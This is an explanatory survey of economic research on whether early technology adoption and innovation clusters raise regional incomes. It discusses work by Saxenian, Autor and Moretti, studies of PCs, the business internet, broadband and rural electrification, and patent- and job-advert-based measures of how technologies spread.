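# Early Technology Adoption, Innovation Clusters and Regional Income: Saxenian, Autor, Moretti and the Case for AI-Readiness Programmes

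## What the claim is and what makes it hard to test

Regional economists study why some parts of a country are richer than others. One long-held answer is that places whose firms adopt a new technology early, and where skilled people gather to work with it, grow richer than places without either advantage. This idea now shapes policy on artificial intelligence. *Mapping the AI economy* (2025), from the Washington research institute Brookings, sorts 195 US metropolitan areas into six tiers of involvement with AI, based on talent, innovation and adoption. In these studies, a region usually means a local labour market, the area within which people both live and work. American researchers often use commuting zones, which are groups of counties linked by daily travel to work. There are 722 of them in the 48 contiguous states. Some studies use states or counties instead.

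The claim combines three things that can happen separately in a region. The region can invent a technology, as the San Francisco Bay Area did with much modern software; economists call such a place the pioneer location. Its firms can be early adopters, using the technology sooner than firms elsewhere, whoever invented it. And its workers can have the skills to use it well, which matter most when a technology raises the output of skilled workers more than that of others, a property called skill complementarity. An insurance town that computerises early with machines from California is an early adopter without inventing anything, while a university town may have plenty of graduates but few firms that use new technology. Brookings' *Building AI cities* similarly separates the invention of digital technologies, which tends to stay in a few places, from their products, which spread widely. A government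 that wants to help a lagging place, one well behind the national level in income, employment or technology use, could pay for laboratories, new equipment in local firms or college courses. Evidence that one of these raises incomes is weak evidence that the other two would.

Three American scholars supply much of the evidence cited for the claim, and their arguments do not depend on one another. AnnaLee Saxenian, a scholar of regional economies at the University of California, Berkeley, compared Silicon Valley with the Route 128 technology district around Boston and argued in 1994 that the Valley pulled ahead because its engineers and firms shared knowledge more freely. David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, studied how work and pay in cities have changed and argued in *The Faltering Escalator of Urban Opportunity* (2020) that cities no longer lift less-educated workers as they once did.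 Enrico Moretti, an economist at Berkeley, studied patents and local pay and argued in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2019) that inventors produce more in larger clusters, which are groups of many firms or inventors in the same field and region.

### A century of convergence, then a slowdown

For about a hundred years, incomes in the poorer parts of the United States grew faster than in the richer parts, a pattern economists call convergence. In *Why Has Regional Income Convergence in the U.S. Declined?*, Ganong and Shoag (2017) estimate that state incomes converged at 1.8 per cent a year from 1880 to 1980, a rate that halves a gap in a little under forty years. The rate from 1990 to 2010 was less than half that, so a gap would take more than seventy-five years to halve, and they found virtually no convergence in the run-up to the 2008 recession.

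Regional convergence slowed in other rich countries too. Chan, Ellingsen and Simpson (2025), in *Spatial Inequality, Regional Growth and Economic Geography*, assembled data on output per head for 287 regions in 18 countries and found that poorer regions caught up about half as fast in 1980–2010 as in 1950–1980.

Whether regional pay in the United States has diverged since 1980 or only converged more slowly depends on how the gap is measured. *Superstar Cities and Left-Behind Places* (Kemeny and Storper, 2020) measures the spread of average hourly pay across commuting zones with a Gini coefficient, which is zero when all places are equal and rises as they move apart. It finds that the spread fell by 49 per cent between 1940 and 1980, then grew by 52 per cent up to 2017, when it was still about a quarter smaller than in 1940. But this calculation gives populous zones more weight. When every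 zone counts equally, the spread stays flat after 1980, so the divergence must come largely from big cities.

Kemeny and Storper's later paper, *The changing shape of spatial income disparities in the United States*, narrowed the divergence down further, to ten commuting zones where average wages in 2019 were at least one and a half times the all-zone average. In San Jose and San Francisco they were about double. The ten zones held 15 per cent of the population and produced 22 per cent of national output. Most other zones kept converging, though for some that meant falling from a high position. The change was milder still among counties. In *Catching Up or Falling Behind?*, Brown and Beckemeyer (2026) estimated that county convergence, after allowing for state, education and industry, slowed from 1.5 per cent a year in 1970–90 to 1.1 per cent in 2010–23. In rural counties it slowed much more,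 from 2.6 to 1.1 per cent.

The divergence is also concentrated among college graduates and top earners. Kemeny and Storper found that regional pay gaps widened after 1980 among college graduates but shrank among workers without a four-year degree in every decade except the 1980s. When they left out the top tenth of national earners, the widening nearly disappeared. *Re-examining Regional Income Convergence* (2023), a US Census Bureau working paper, attributes more than half of the divergence between states since 1969 to the top one per cent of the income distribution.

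Moretti reports that from 1980 to 2010 average pay rose significantly more in cities with large high-tech clusters than in cities without them. Fabian Eckert and his co-authors found in the World Economic Forum's *The US has seen explosive wage growth since 1980* (2019) that pay grew faster in denser places only in skilled tradable services, such as finance, software and consulting, which can be sold to customers far away. In all other industries, wage growth was unrelated to population density.

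Computers could explain that pattern, but so could other causes. Ganong and Shoag attribute it to housing. Workers used to move from poor states to rich ones, which held down wages in the rich states and narrowed the gap. Then building restrictions pushed up house prices in high-income places, and less-skilled workers stopped coming. Kemeny and Storper argue that a major new technology first concentrates demand for skilled workers in a few places, and that this demand spreads out once the technology becomes routine. Both forces could have operated at once.

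### Why gathering in one place might pay

Economists use "agglomeration" to mean both the gathering of firms and workers in one place and the productivity gains that may follow. The standard account of those gains goes back to the economist Alfred Marshall, who described three sources in 1890.

Marshall identified three ways firms gain from locating near others in their industry. The first is shared suppliers. A company that repairs chip-making equipment needs many customers to cover its costs, so it opens where chip makers are already numerous, and each of them then gets quicker and cheaper repairs. The second is a shared pool of labour. An engineer with a narrow speciality can change employers without moving house, and employers who need that speciality can find it, so people end up in jobs that suit them better. The third is knowledge that passes between firms through conversation, job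 changes and imitation, so that, in a phrase of Marshall's that Moretti quotes, "the mysteries of the trade become no mysteries". Economists call this a knowledge spillover, because useful knowledge reaches people who did not pay for it.

If these gains exist, they should show up in pay, because employers who got nothing in return for high local wages would move somewhere cheaper. *Location, Location, Location* (Card, Rothstein and Yi, 2023) estimated an elasticity of 0.068 between the size of a commuting zone and its average wage. This means that average pay is about 0.068 per cent higher for each 1 per cent increase in size, so a zone twice as large pays about 5 per cent more. This comparison of averages does not by itself show that size, or technology, raised anybody's pay.

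### Sorting, reverse causation and local prices

Sorting means that more able people choose certain places, so that a place looks productive because of who lives there. In an invented example, two cities have 100 workers each, and in both cities engineers earn $100,000 and clerks earn $50,000. Northport has 60 engineers and 40 clerks, so its average pay is $80,000. Southfield has 20 engineers and 80 clerks, so its average is $60,000. Northport looks a third richer, but a clerk who moves there from Southfield still earns $50,000. Her move raises Southfield's average to about $60,100 and lowers Northport's to about $79,700, though nobody's pay has changed. If Southfield's mayor instead persuaded 20 of Northport's engineers to move, Southfield's average would rise to about $66,700. That would look like a success for the mayor's technology strategy, even though Southfield's clerks would earn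 no more than before.

Card and colleagues followed American workers through Census Bureau employment records for 2010–2018 and attributed about half of the variation in average pay between commuting zones to the workers and half to the places. Ordinary statistical controls would have missed much of the workers' share. In survey data, they found that around 150 personal characteristics and detailed industry codes explained only about 30 per cent of the variance in pay between zones, evidently because employers reward abilities that surveys do not record.

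Reverse causation is the possibility that income comes first and technology follows, because rich firms can afford new equipment and rich households can afford new gadgets. Brookings' *AI seems everywhere, but regional readiness is uneven* reports figures from the AI company Anthropic on use of its chatbot Claude. Use in Washington, D.C., was 3.82 times what population alone would predict, while use in Mississippi was about a fifth of the predicted level. These figures may reflect existing income rather than predict which places will prosper. Average wages in the Washington commuting zone were already 1.72 times the all-zone average in 2019, before Claude existed. Kemeny and Storper found that today's superstar cities have ranked near the top for income since at least 1940, long before the personal computer. Something else, such as a strong university, could also produce both the income and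 the early use.

Measuring a possible cause before its supposed effect helps a little with this problem. Ganong and Shoag faced it with housing, since high incomes might lead states to regulate building rather than the other way round. They ranked states by the number of land-use court cases around 1965, before income convergence broke down, and found that convergence slowed after 1985 only in states with a high tendency to regulate.

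Local prices create a different difficulty, because a region's pay can rise without its residents being able to buy more. Stanford's *The Geography of Jobs*, on Moretti's 2012 book *The New Geography of Jobs*, gives a striking comparison: a high-school graduate in San Jose averaged $68,009 a year, and a college graduate in Bakersfield, an inland Californian city, $65,411. Those are nominal figures, in plain dollars. Real pay allows for what the dollars buy, and San Jose is a very expensive place to live. Ganong and Shoag worked out the difference for lawyers and janitors, comparing the New York area with the Deep South:

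| Extra pay in the New York area | 1960, before housing costs | 1960, after housing costs | 2010, before housing costs | 2010, after housing costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 38% | 39% | 46% | 39% |
| Janitors | 84% | 70% | 28% | −7% |

A New York lawyer spent 21 per cent of their income on housing, while a janitor spent 52 per cent. Moving to New York was still a good choice for the lawyer but had become a bad one for the janitor. Across all workers, Card and colleagues found that local housing costs at least cancel out the extra pay in higher-wage zones.

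Kemeny and Storper, however, adjusted household incomes for local living costs and found that regional gaps had still widened. They compare the households living in each place, including differences in their skills, while Card and colleagues ask what a given worker gains by working there. San Jose can remain richer than Bakersfield after rent because of who its residents are, even if a worker who moves there from Bakersfield gains nothing. People who already own houses in San Jose do gain from the high prices that keep newcomers out.

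### Fixed effects, event studies and instrumental variables

Researchers rarely get to hand out technology to regions at random, so they lean on three statistical methods.

A fixed effect is a constant that the researcher gives to each worker (or firm, or city) in data that cover several years. It absorbs everything about the worker that stays the same, including talent that surveys don't record, and leaves only the changes in the worker's own pay. In the example above, the clerk's pay does not change when she moves to Northport, so the method correctly estimates the city's effect at zero. If Northport's employers had paid everyone 10 per cent more, her pay would have risen to $55,000 and the method would have estimated the effect at 10 per cent.

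Comparing people's pay before and after they move cannot separate the effect of the place from that of other changes at the same time, such as a promotion. Card and colleagues found a less obvious problem. People who move to a higher-paying zone tend to leave an employer that paid well for the old zone and join one that pays poorly for the new one. The comparison then understates the effect of the place. Card and colleagues corrected for this by also giving each employer a fixed effect.

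An event study lines up people or places by the date something happened to them and tracks the outcome year by year before and after. If inventors' patent output was already rising before they moved to a big cluster, the cluster did not cause the rise. Moretti tracked inventors for five years before and after a change in cluster size and reported that their output rose only after the change.

Researchers use an instrumental variable to deal with reverse causation. They look for an outside influence that changes how much technology a region has and affects its income in no other way. Suppose a company lays fast internet cable along old railway lines, regardless of how prosperous the towns are. In towns on the lines, the share of firms using new software ends up 20 percentage points higher than elsewhere, and pay ends up 1 per cent higher. Dividing 1 by 20 gives a rise in pay of 0.05 per cent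 for each extra percentage point of software use. Because the cable route did not depend on the towns' wealth, the estimate does not reflect richer towns adopting more software. However, the method assumes that the railway lines affect pay only through the software. If old railway towns also attract warehouses, the estimate is wrong, and the data alone may not reveal it.

Moretti's instrument predicted a cluster's growth from the growth of its firms' laboratories in other cities. Such a test depends on execution as much as design. In 2026 the *American Economic Review*, which had published his study in 2021, accepted a comment on it by Michael Wiebe. Wiebe explained in *The Effect of High-Tech Statistical Analysis on the P-values of Top Researchers* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, that the event study used the wrong model and the instrument contained a coding error. After fixing both,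 he no longer found an effect of cluster size on patenting.

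## How early use of a technology raises local pay

Wiebe's correction concerns places where people invent things. Most regions buy new technology rather than invent it, so the case for adopting it early depends on how it affects local workers.

Suppose a new machine makes accountants much faster and does little for filing clerks. A firm with many accountants gains more from it than a firm with many clerks. Accountants also cost less, relative to clerks, in towns that have plenty of them, so firms in those towns buy the machine first. Output per worker rises there, employers compete for accountants, and accountants' pay goes up. Clerks' pay may stay the same, or fall if the machine takes over their work. The town's average pay rises only if the accountants gain more in total than the clerks lose.

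### A model of who buys first

Beaudry, Doms and Lewis (2010) turned this reasoning into a model in *Should the PC be Considered a Technological Revolution?* In the model, firms choose between two methods of production. The old method combines skilled workers, other workers and ordinary equipment. The new one replaces the equipment with personal computers and relies more heavily on skilled workers. Firms everywhere can rent PCs at the same price, but the new method produces more per worker than the old one only where many people are skilled.

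Under the old method, relative pay follows ordinary supply and demand:

skilled wage ÷ other wage = [a ÷ (1 − a)] × (S ÷ U)^(σ − 1)

S and U are the numbers of skilled and other workers in the town, and a is the weight of skilled work in production. The parameter σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily a firm can substitute one kind of worker for the other. Because σ − 1 is negative, the extra pay of skilled workers (the skill premium) shrinks as they become more plentiful.

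How firms respond to the arrival of PCs depends on the ratio of skilled to other workers. Below a lower threshold, firms don't adopt PCs and pay doesn't change. Above an upper threshold, every firm switches to PCs. Between the two, both the old and new methods are in use, and an extra skilled worker shifts some production to the new method without lowering the pay premium for skill.

The invented towns below follow the model's equations, with σ at 0.5, a at about 0.47 and a lower threshold of 25 skilled workers per 100 others.

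| Skilled workers per 100 others | Premium before PCs | Premium after PCs | Change in skilled pay | Change in other workers' pay | Change in average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 125% | 125% | none | none | none |
| 36 | 50% | 80% | +13% | −6% | +0.8% |
| 49 | 29% | 80% | +25% | −11% | +2.7% |

The premium should rise most in the town with the most skilled workers, because it started lowest there, but it should not end up higher than in the other towns. Here firms buy PCs because skilled workers are cheap, so the heaviest users cannot be the places where skilled workers cost most. If PCs had been spread among towns at random, one would expect the heaviest users to have the highest premiums afterwards.

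Other workers in the two towns that adopt lose out because the new method draws away many of the skilled colleagues they used to benefit from. So average pay may rise only slightly while the pay gap between graduates and everyone else widens a great deal.

Beaudry and colleagues showed that their main predictions still hold when workers can move. Skilled workers then tend to gather where many already live, because PCs keep their pay from falling as their numbers grow. This clustering could look like a knowledge spillover, although the model contains none.

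### Personal computers, 1980 to 2000

To test the model, Beaudry and colleagues used a marketing company's surveys of about 160,000 workplaces in 217 US metropolitan areas. They compared each workplace with others of similar size in the same industry, such as a large bank in one city with large banks elsewhere. Workplaces in the San Francisco area had 0.12 more PCs per employee than similar ones in Scranton, Pennsylvania, in 1990, and 0.16 more in 2000. PCs spread everywhere over that decade, and the median area went from one for every six workers to one for every two. In earlier work on 160 areas, Doms and Lewis also found the highest PC use in the Bay Area, according to a San Francisco Fed letter.

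The differences between areas were related to education much as the model implies. An area whose ratio of skilled to other workers was 10 per cent higher in 1980 had about 1.5 more PCs per 100 employees in 2000, though the gap was somewhat smaller once the researchers allowed for industries and population. Its college premium, the pay gap between people with four years of college and people who stopped at high school, rose by 0.7 percentage points more over the two decades.

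In 1980, 16 per cent of workers in Hickory, North Carolina, counted as college-educated, compared with 44 per cent in Tallahassee, Florida. Given that gap, the estimates imply that graduates' pay relative to high-school leavers' rose roughly 15 per cent more in Tallahassee, a difference about as large as the whole rise in the average city.

The unusual prediction held too. In 1980 the college premium was lower where graduates were plentiful, but by 2000 this relationship had disappeared. Cities with more PCs per worker in 2000 had neither higher nor lower premiums than other cities. Among individuals, however, a 2001 survey found that the college premium was 15 percentage points larger for people who used computers at work than for people who did not. The city figures do not support the conclusion a mayor might draw from the individual figures alone, that computers would make the city's graduates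 better paid than graduates elsewhere.

Reverse causation is a worry, because graduates might have moved before 1980 to places that were about to do well. Beaudry and colleagues therefore used differences in education from long before the PC, measured by the educational mix of each area's workers in 1940 and the share of 15-to-19-year-olds enrolled in school in 1880. The highest enrolment was in smaller places such as Bellingham, Washington, and Kokomo, Indiana. An area with enrolment ten percentage points higher in 1880 had 4.5 per cent more skilled workers, relative to others, a century later. These old differences also predicted PC use and the rise in the college premium.

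Beaudry and colleagues also checked the decades before the PC. Areas with many skilled workers in 1980 had not seen unusual growth in the college premium between the 1940s and 1980, so the later rise did not continue an older trend. Berger and Frey (2016), in *Did the Computer Revolution Shift the Fortunes of U.S. Cities?*, found a break at a similar date in the job titles in official census classifications. New titles in the 1970s mostly called for routine skills, but after 1980 they appeared mainly in work that needed abstract skills, and new jobs shifted towards cities whose workers had analytical and interactive skills.

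Cheaper trade between cities could have produced the same pattern in pay, but it would also have moved skill-intensive industries to the educated cities, and they hardly moved. Changes in industry mix between 1980 and 2000 absorbed only about 2 per cent of the initial differences in education. Scranton, one of the least educated areas, had one of the larger shifts towards skill-intensive industries.

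Beaudry and colleagues concede that the old census figures cannot separate the effect of education from that of other advantages a town with good schools in 1880 may have gained by 1980. The design also has a limit that matters more for policy. The historical differences changed how many skilled workers a town had, and firms then chose how many PCs to buy. So the study gives good reason to think that educated places responded differently to the PC, but not that Hickory would have caught up by buying as many PCs as Tallahassee, since in the model its firms were right to buy fewer.

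The evidence on average pay is much weaker than the evidence on the college premium. After controlling for industry and population, areas with more skilled workers in 1980 had slower growth in average pay in the 1980s and faster growth in the 1990s. For a typical difference in education between cities, the effect was about 1.3 percentage points in each decade, so the two roughly cancel. Without those controls, pay in these areas grew faster in both decades. The slower growth in the 1980s may have come from firms losing output while they reorganised around PCs, as some theories of major technologies suggest. But because the result depends on the controls, it is weak evidence that PCs made whole regions richer.

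### The business internet and 163 counties

*The Internet and Local Wages* (Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein, 2009) examines average pay from 1995, when firms were only beginning to notice the commercial internet, to 2000. By 2000 most large workplaces had email and web browsing, so these could explain little about differences between places. The paper therefore focuses on "advanced internet", meaning at least two more demanding uses, such as online purchasing, customer service or software that links a firm's departments. Large firms spent tens of millions of dollars on such projects and needed skilled staff to run them.

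Forman and colleagues used data on 86,879 private workplaces with more than 100 employees to estimate the share of workplaces with advanced internet in each of 2,743 counties. They compared this share with the growth in average weekly pay, controlling for each county's earlier income, population, education and patenting, and for internet use at home.

Across all counties, greater use was associated with very slightly faster pay growth. In a county with average use, 8.9 per cent of workplaces, pay grew about a quarter of a percentage point more over five years than in a county with none. Average pay growth in the period was around 20 per cent.

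The relationship was much larger in 163 counties that had more than 150,000 people in 1990 and ranked in the top quarter for income, education and the presence of industries that make or rely heavily on information technology. These counties held 42 per cent of the US population. Pay there rose by 28.6 per cent, and Forman and colleagues linked 6.5 percentage points of that to advanced internet. In the other counties pay rose by 20.5 per cent, with about 0.2 points linked to advanced internet. By these estimates, advanced internet accounts for more than half of the gap in pay growth between the two groups.

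In the *American Economic Review* in 2012, Forman and colleagues called the result a puzzle. The technology had spread widely, but the pay gains went to about 6 per cent of counties. No single advantage accounted for the difference. Having many IT-using firms, for instance, made no statistically significant difference on its own. The relationship between use of the technology and pay gains was strong where the advantages came together.

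Even in the favoured group, heavy use did not guarantee rising pay. Boulder in Colorado and Travis County in Texas, which contains Austin, combined heavy use with rapid pay growth, while Kalamazoo, Michigan, and Madison County, Alabama, home of Huntsville, had heavy use and below-average growth. Only Hudson County, New Jersey, combined light use with especially fast growth. The job market seems to be part of the explanation, since employers have little need to raise pay when they can hire unemployed graduates. Among 532 metropolitan counties, advanced internet use was associated with higher pay only where unemployment was below the median, and there was no link in the declining industrial states of the rust belt.

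Forman and colleagues ran several checks on whether the internet caused the gains. The most persuasive compares pay year by year from 1990. Between 1991 and 1995, before internet use spread among businesses, counties that later used it heavily showed no unusual pay growth, whether or not they were among the 163. Pay in the 163 began to pull away in 1996, so the gains are unlikely to be just the continuation of an older trend.

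They also tried instrumental variables. One was the number of programmers that local firms employed in other counties, who could help with an internet project wherever the firm carried it out. Another was based on the mix of local industries, since some industries adopted the internet faster than others across the country. A useful instrument has to shift adoption noticeably, which economists measure with an F-statistic, usually looking for a value above ten. For the estimate across all counties, it was 14 for the programmers and under 3 for the industry mix. The results broadly agreed with the simpler estimates but were noisy and add only modest support.

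The timing does not rule out one rival explanation, the dot-com boom, which also took off in the middle of the decade and raised demand for programmers in many of the same counties. Removing Santa Clara, where pay grew by more than 80 per cent in five years, did not change the result, which is some evidence against that explanation. But Forman and colleagues could not tell whether the gains went mainly to IT workers or to skilled workers in general, because consistent county figures for programmers' pay began only in 1999. Their pay figures were also nominal, so some of the gain may have gone to landlords through higher rents. The relationship is too well timed to dismiss, but the share of pay growth it explains is less certain than the single figure of "more than half" suggests.

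*The Internet Is Everywhere, but the Payoff Is Not*, a plainer summary by the same researchers in *Communications of the ACM*, offers three explanations for the gains in the favoured counties. Big cities already had the infrastructure and the firms able to invest. The technology may have raised the pay of skilled workers only. And a firm in a large city could more easily find a programmer with an unusual combination of skills. The researchers could not choose between these explanations. They doubted that broadband subsidies, on which the 2009 US stimulus package spent more than $7 billion, would raise pay in poor and isolated regions in the short run, but thought the gains might spread over 20 or 30 years.

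### Broadband in Norway

A study from Norway provides a cleaner test and separates skilled workers from the rest. A public programme there installed broadband access points, but its funding was limited, so broadband became available to firms in some places before others. *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad, 2015) uses this staggered rollout much as the last section used the invented cable route.

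They found that when firms had broadband, skilled workers became more productive and did better in the labour market, while unskilled workers became less productive and did worse. The study gives firmer causal evidence on who gains than either American study. That evidence depends on the roll-out not favouring places that were already growing, but this assumption is more plausible for a government programme short of money than for firms that choose their own software.

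The Norwegian result may also help explain the American puzzle. Suppose, for illustration, that broadband raises skilled workers' pay by 2 per cent and lowers everyone else's by 1 per cent in every town. Total pay would rise by 0.5 per cent in a town where skilled workers earn half of all pay, and fall by 0.4 per cent in a town where they earn a fifth. The gap between the towns would grow even if every firm in both adopted broadband on the same day. A region's average pay can therefore be a poor guide to whether the technology worked, and a rise in that average may hide losses for most of the region's workers.

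### Electricity on American farms

Rural electrification in the United States is the main evidence that early access to a technology can do a lot for a backward area, even though early access to broadband does little. In *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification*, Lewis and Severnini (2017) followed the spread of the power grid between 1930 and 1960. Fewer than one farm household in ten had electricity at the start and nearly all did by the end, so they compared counties that got it sooner with counties that got it later.

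In the short run, electricity increased farm employment, farm population and rural property values. It had little effect on the local economy outside farming. The benefits exceeded the cost of the lines even where few people lived. Rural counties that got electricity early then grew faster, and their advantage lasted for decades after the whole country had power.

These outcomes don't measure pay, since higher land values benefit landowners and a larger farm workforce may earn no more per head. The study still shows that a rural area can gain from early access without first having a large educated workforce. It infers cause from the order in which the grid reached different counties. If power companies went first to counties with better prospects, some of the later growth would have happened anyway, so the result is less secure than one from a lottery.

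A newsletter essay by katieauth, *Studies show rural electrification has little near-term economic impact*, describes an experiment that randomly extended the grid in rural Kenya and found no economically meaningful effect 5 to 15 months after connection. India's national programme raised electricity use between 2005 and 2014 without much effect on growth. In response, katieauth argues that the American gains took decades to appear and that critics stop measuring too early.

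That objection to the Kenyan study is fair, but it applies less to the evidence from Rwanda. Masselus et al. (2024) returned to 41 Rwandan communities up to ten years after the grid had reached them. Almost half of the households still had no connection. Connected households used little electricity and few appliances, and their use had not grown over time. Masselus et al. concluded that economic development is a poor reason to spend money on extending the grid, and that fairness is a better one. The American study covered a longer period, but a later boom in Rwanda seems unlikely if electricity use is not growing.

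American farms probably gained from electricity because they already had productive work that it could improve. A new technology can complement things other than a college education, so a region with few graduates is not always at a disadvantage. Beaudry and colleagues cite work by the economic historians Claudia Goldin and Kenneth Sokoloff on nineteenth-century American factories, which relied on less-skilled labour and so grew up in the North, where farming left more such workers free.

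This evidence suggests that early adoption raises local pay where a region already has the workers and firms the technology needs. For computers and the internet, those were mostly graduates and large firms with IT experience, and the gains went mainly to skilled workers. The evidence that such technologies raised skilled workers' pay is strong. The evidence that they raised a whole region's average pay is weaker and rests heavily on 163 counties during a boom. These studies give little support to programmes that buy equipment for places without the matching skills, and the American farms are an exception only in that they already had what the technology needed.

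## How long an early lead lasts

A new technology may first raise pay in regions that already have the right workers. Forman and colleagues guessed that the gains from the business internet might take 20 or 30 years to spread to other regions. Testing that guess requires studying more than one technology, because the PC or broadband might be a special case. *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) follows more than a thousand technologies from the places that invented them to the places that later hired people to work with them.

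### Following technologies through patents and job adverts

The researchers collected the two-word phrases in about three million patents filed by American inventors between 1976 and 2014. They dropped phrases in common use before 1970 and phrases that appeared only in little-cited patents. That left about 36,000, which included "fingerprint sensor" but also "greenhouse gases" and "performance metrics". To remove phrases that didn't name a technology, they kept only those whose Wikipedia article had sections typical of one, such as "applications" or "operation". This filter agreed with trained human readers 73 per cent of the time, so the list contains mistakes, but a hand-cleaned version gave similar results.

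Each technology then received an emergence year and one or more pioneer locations. The emergence year is when patents mentioning the technology pass a minimum number and begin at least five years of rapid growth, such as 1995 for hybrid electric vehicles and 2001 for the smartphone. The pioneer locations are the leading metropolitan areas that together produced at least half of the technology's patents in its first ten years. For hybrid vehicles, these are Detroit with 33 per cent of the patents, Ann Arbor with 10 and Indianapolis with 8. Digital imaging has six, led by Rochester, New York, the home of Kodak. The final list has 1,286 technologies.

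Most inventions never matter much to business. To find the ones that did, the team searched 321,373 earnings calls, in which executives of listed companies discuss results with investors. Only 276 technologies came up in more than 100 calls, but those 276 account for about three-quarters of the job adverts that mention any new technology. The adverts came from a database of roughly 200 million online postings, and 51 million of those from 2010 to 2019 mention at least one technology on the list. In a hand check of 1,000 adverts, about nine in ten mentions described part of the job, such as entering data on a touch screen.

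### Two birthplaces and a slow spread

Silicon Valley and the Northeast Corridor, defined here as Boston, New York, Philadelphia and Washington, account for 56 per cent of the pioneer locations of the 276 most important technologies, split about evenly between them. Five metropolitan areas produced 42 per cent of the patents that mention these technologies, while the five largest job markets hold 19 per cent of American workers. The more often executives talked about a technology, the more concentrated its origins were. Pioneer locations also tend to have many graduates and a lot of university research. These figures cover only inventors in the United States, so they don't measure how much of a technology came from abroad.

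To measure how the jobs spread, Kalyani and colleagues divided each area's share of the job adverts for a technology by its share of all job adverts. An area with 1 per cent of all adverts and 3 per cent of smartphone adverts scores 3. If smartphone jobs were spread like other jobs, every area would score 1. The researchers then calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their average. It is zero when all areas score the same.

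For the average technology, this measure of hiring concentration starts at 8.27 and falls by 0.153 a year, or about a fifth in the first decade. The widely quoted "around 50 years" to full dispersion comes from dividing 8.27 by 0.153, which gives 54.

The 50-year figure extends a straight line well past the data, since the adverts cover only ten years and the oldest technologies date from the late 1970s. When the researchers compared old technologies with young ones, instead of following the same technologies over time, the line reached zero after 82 years for the most important technologies. Other measures of concentration gave between 51 and 85 years. Zero is a very demanding standard, though, because even college graduates aren't evenly spread across the country. Their coefficient is 2.9, and at a fall of 0.153 a year, technology jobs would reach that level after about 35 years. "Several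 decades" is a safer reading than any exact number, and it is somewhat slower than Forman and colleagues hoped.

### Fewer graduates as a technology ages

New technologies at first create jobs mainly for graduates. For the most important technologies, 57.1 per cent of jobs needed a degree in the emergence year, while 30.3 per cent of American workers held one in 2015. The share then falls by 0.23 percentage points a year, to 54.8 per cent after ten years and 50.2 per cent after thirty. Jobs in a technology invented when a worker left school therefore still go disproportionately to graduates when that worker is nearly fifty. At this pace, the jobs would take 117 years to become as open to non-graduates as the average job.

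Following the same technologies over time gives a higher initial share of jobs that need a degree and a faster fall, from 63.9 per cent to 59.0 after ten years and 49.1 after thirty. Both methods put the share at about half after thirty years, but their results differ for later years.

For these percentages, Kalyani and colleagues gave each advert the share of graduates in its occupation, because too few adverts state a degree requirement in a usable form. The share therefore falls when a technology moves into occupations with fewer graduates, for example from software engineers to shop assistants, but it would not fall if an employer stopped asking engineers for degrees.

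*The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* (Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo, 2026), a larger study covering 6,259 technologies and 300 million adverts, found a similar pattern over a longer period. The share of jobs needing a degree again began at 57 per cent and fell to 34 per cent after 80 years, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026). The number of jobs tied to a technology peaked about 35 years after it appeared, so much of the hiring comes long after the period of early adoption.

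Less-educated workers start to get these jobs either because the technology becomes easier to use or because people learn how to use it. The adverts give some support to the first explanation. As technologies age, fewer adverts involve researching, developing or producing them, and this change accounts for about a fifth of the fall in the degree share. Training explains none of the fall. Employers who asked for training or experience with a technology tended to be hiring in occupations with more graduates, so training seems to accompany a degree rather than replace one.

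### The pioneers keep the skilled jobs

Kalyani and colleagues compared job adverts for high-skill occupations, where more than 60 per cent of workers are graduates, with those for low-skill occupations, where fewer than 30 per cent are. Pioneer locations begin with a large lead in both, which takes about 31 years to disappear in low-skill adverts and about 45 years in high-skill ones.

The table applies these estimates to a hypothetical region that posts 2 per cent of the country's job adverts. If the region were not a pioneer, it would also post 2 per cent of the adverts for the technology.

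| Years since the technology emerged | Region's share of high-skill adverts | Region's share of low-skill adverts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| 30 | 2.9% | 2.1% |

After thirty years the region still has nearly 50% more high-skill adverts than its size would predict, while its low-skill adverts are almost in proportion to its size.

How long the lead lasts also depends on the kind of work. Smartphone design jobs are still mostly in Silicon Valley, while sales and repair jobs are everywhere. Adverts for using a technology spread more than twice as fast as adverts for researching, developing or producing it. Pioneer locations start with roughly three times their expected share of the research and production adverts, and the researchers found no statistically clear decline in that lead. They sorted the adverts by looking for words such as "research" and "to design"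 near the technology's name, and a hand check found that this was right only about two-thirds of the time. Such errors make the two groups look more alike, so the real difference is probably larger.

Concentration across areas falls by 1.8 per cent a year, but concentration across industries falls by only 0.4 per cent, which is hard to tell from no change. A region without the industry that uses a technology may therefore wait longer for the technology's jobs than the average suggests.

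### What job adverts leave out

Job adverts can exaggerate the number of people at work, because employers may not fill every opening, and those whose staff keep leaving advertise the same jobs repeatedly.

Adverts also can't show the jobs that a technology destroys. A warehouse that buys barcode scanners may advertise for people to operate them, but it won't advertise the stock clerk jobs it no longer needs. A region could gain adverts for jobs using a new technology while its total employment falls.

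A subtler problem is that employers stop mentioning technologies that everyone uses. Hardly any office job advert mentions the telephone, for example. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". The adverts that still name an old technology may be for more specialised jobs, which would make work with that technology look more concentrated and more skilled than it is. Kalyani and colleagues limit the problem by leaving out technologies as old as electricity, but it could still explain some of the slow spread they find.

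The adverts also cover some employers better than others. According to *New Skills, Higher Pay?* (Koll, Li and Tavares, 2026), the company that compiles them, now called Lightcast, acknowledges that the vacancies it misses are often in small firms and union hiring halls. If lagging places rely more on small firms, the adverts will understate their share of technology jobs.

Most importantly for regional income, a count of job adverts does not show whether the people who take these jobs earn more than they otherwise would have.

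### Why new work pays more for a while

In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) study job titles that did not exist in an earlier period and offer an explanation of why this new work should pay well at first and less well later.

Suppose hospitals begin to use a new kind of scanner. At first few people can operate it, so hospitals compete for them and their pay rises above that of colleagues with similar schooling. The high pay attracts others, colleges start courses, and after some years there are plenty of operators. The hospitals need the scans as much as before, but the extra pay shrinks because the expertise is no longer scarce. In this account, expertise must be both necessary and scarce to earn a premium. It goes beyond skill complementarity because the technology creates tasks that nobody has yet learned.

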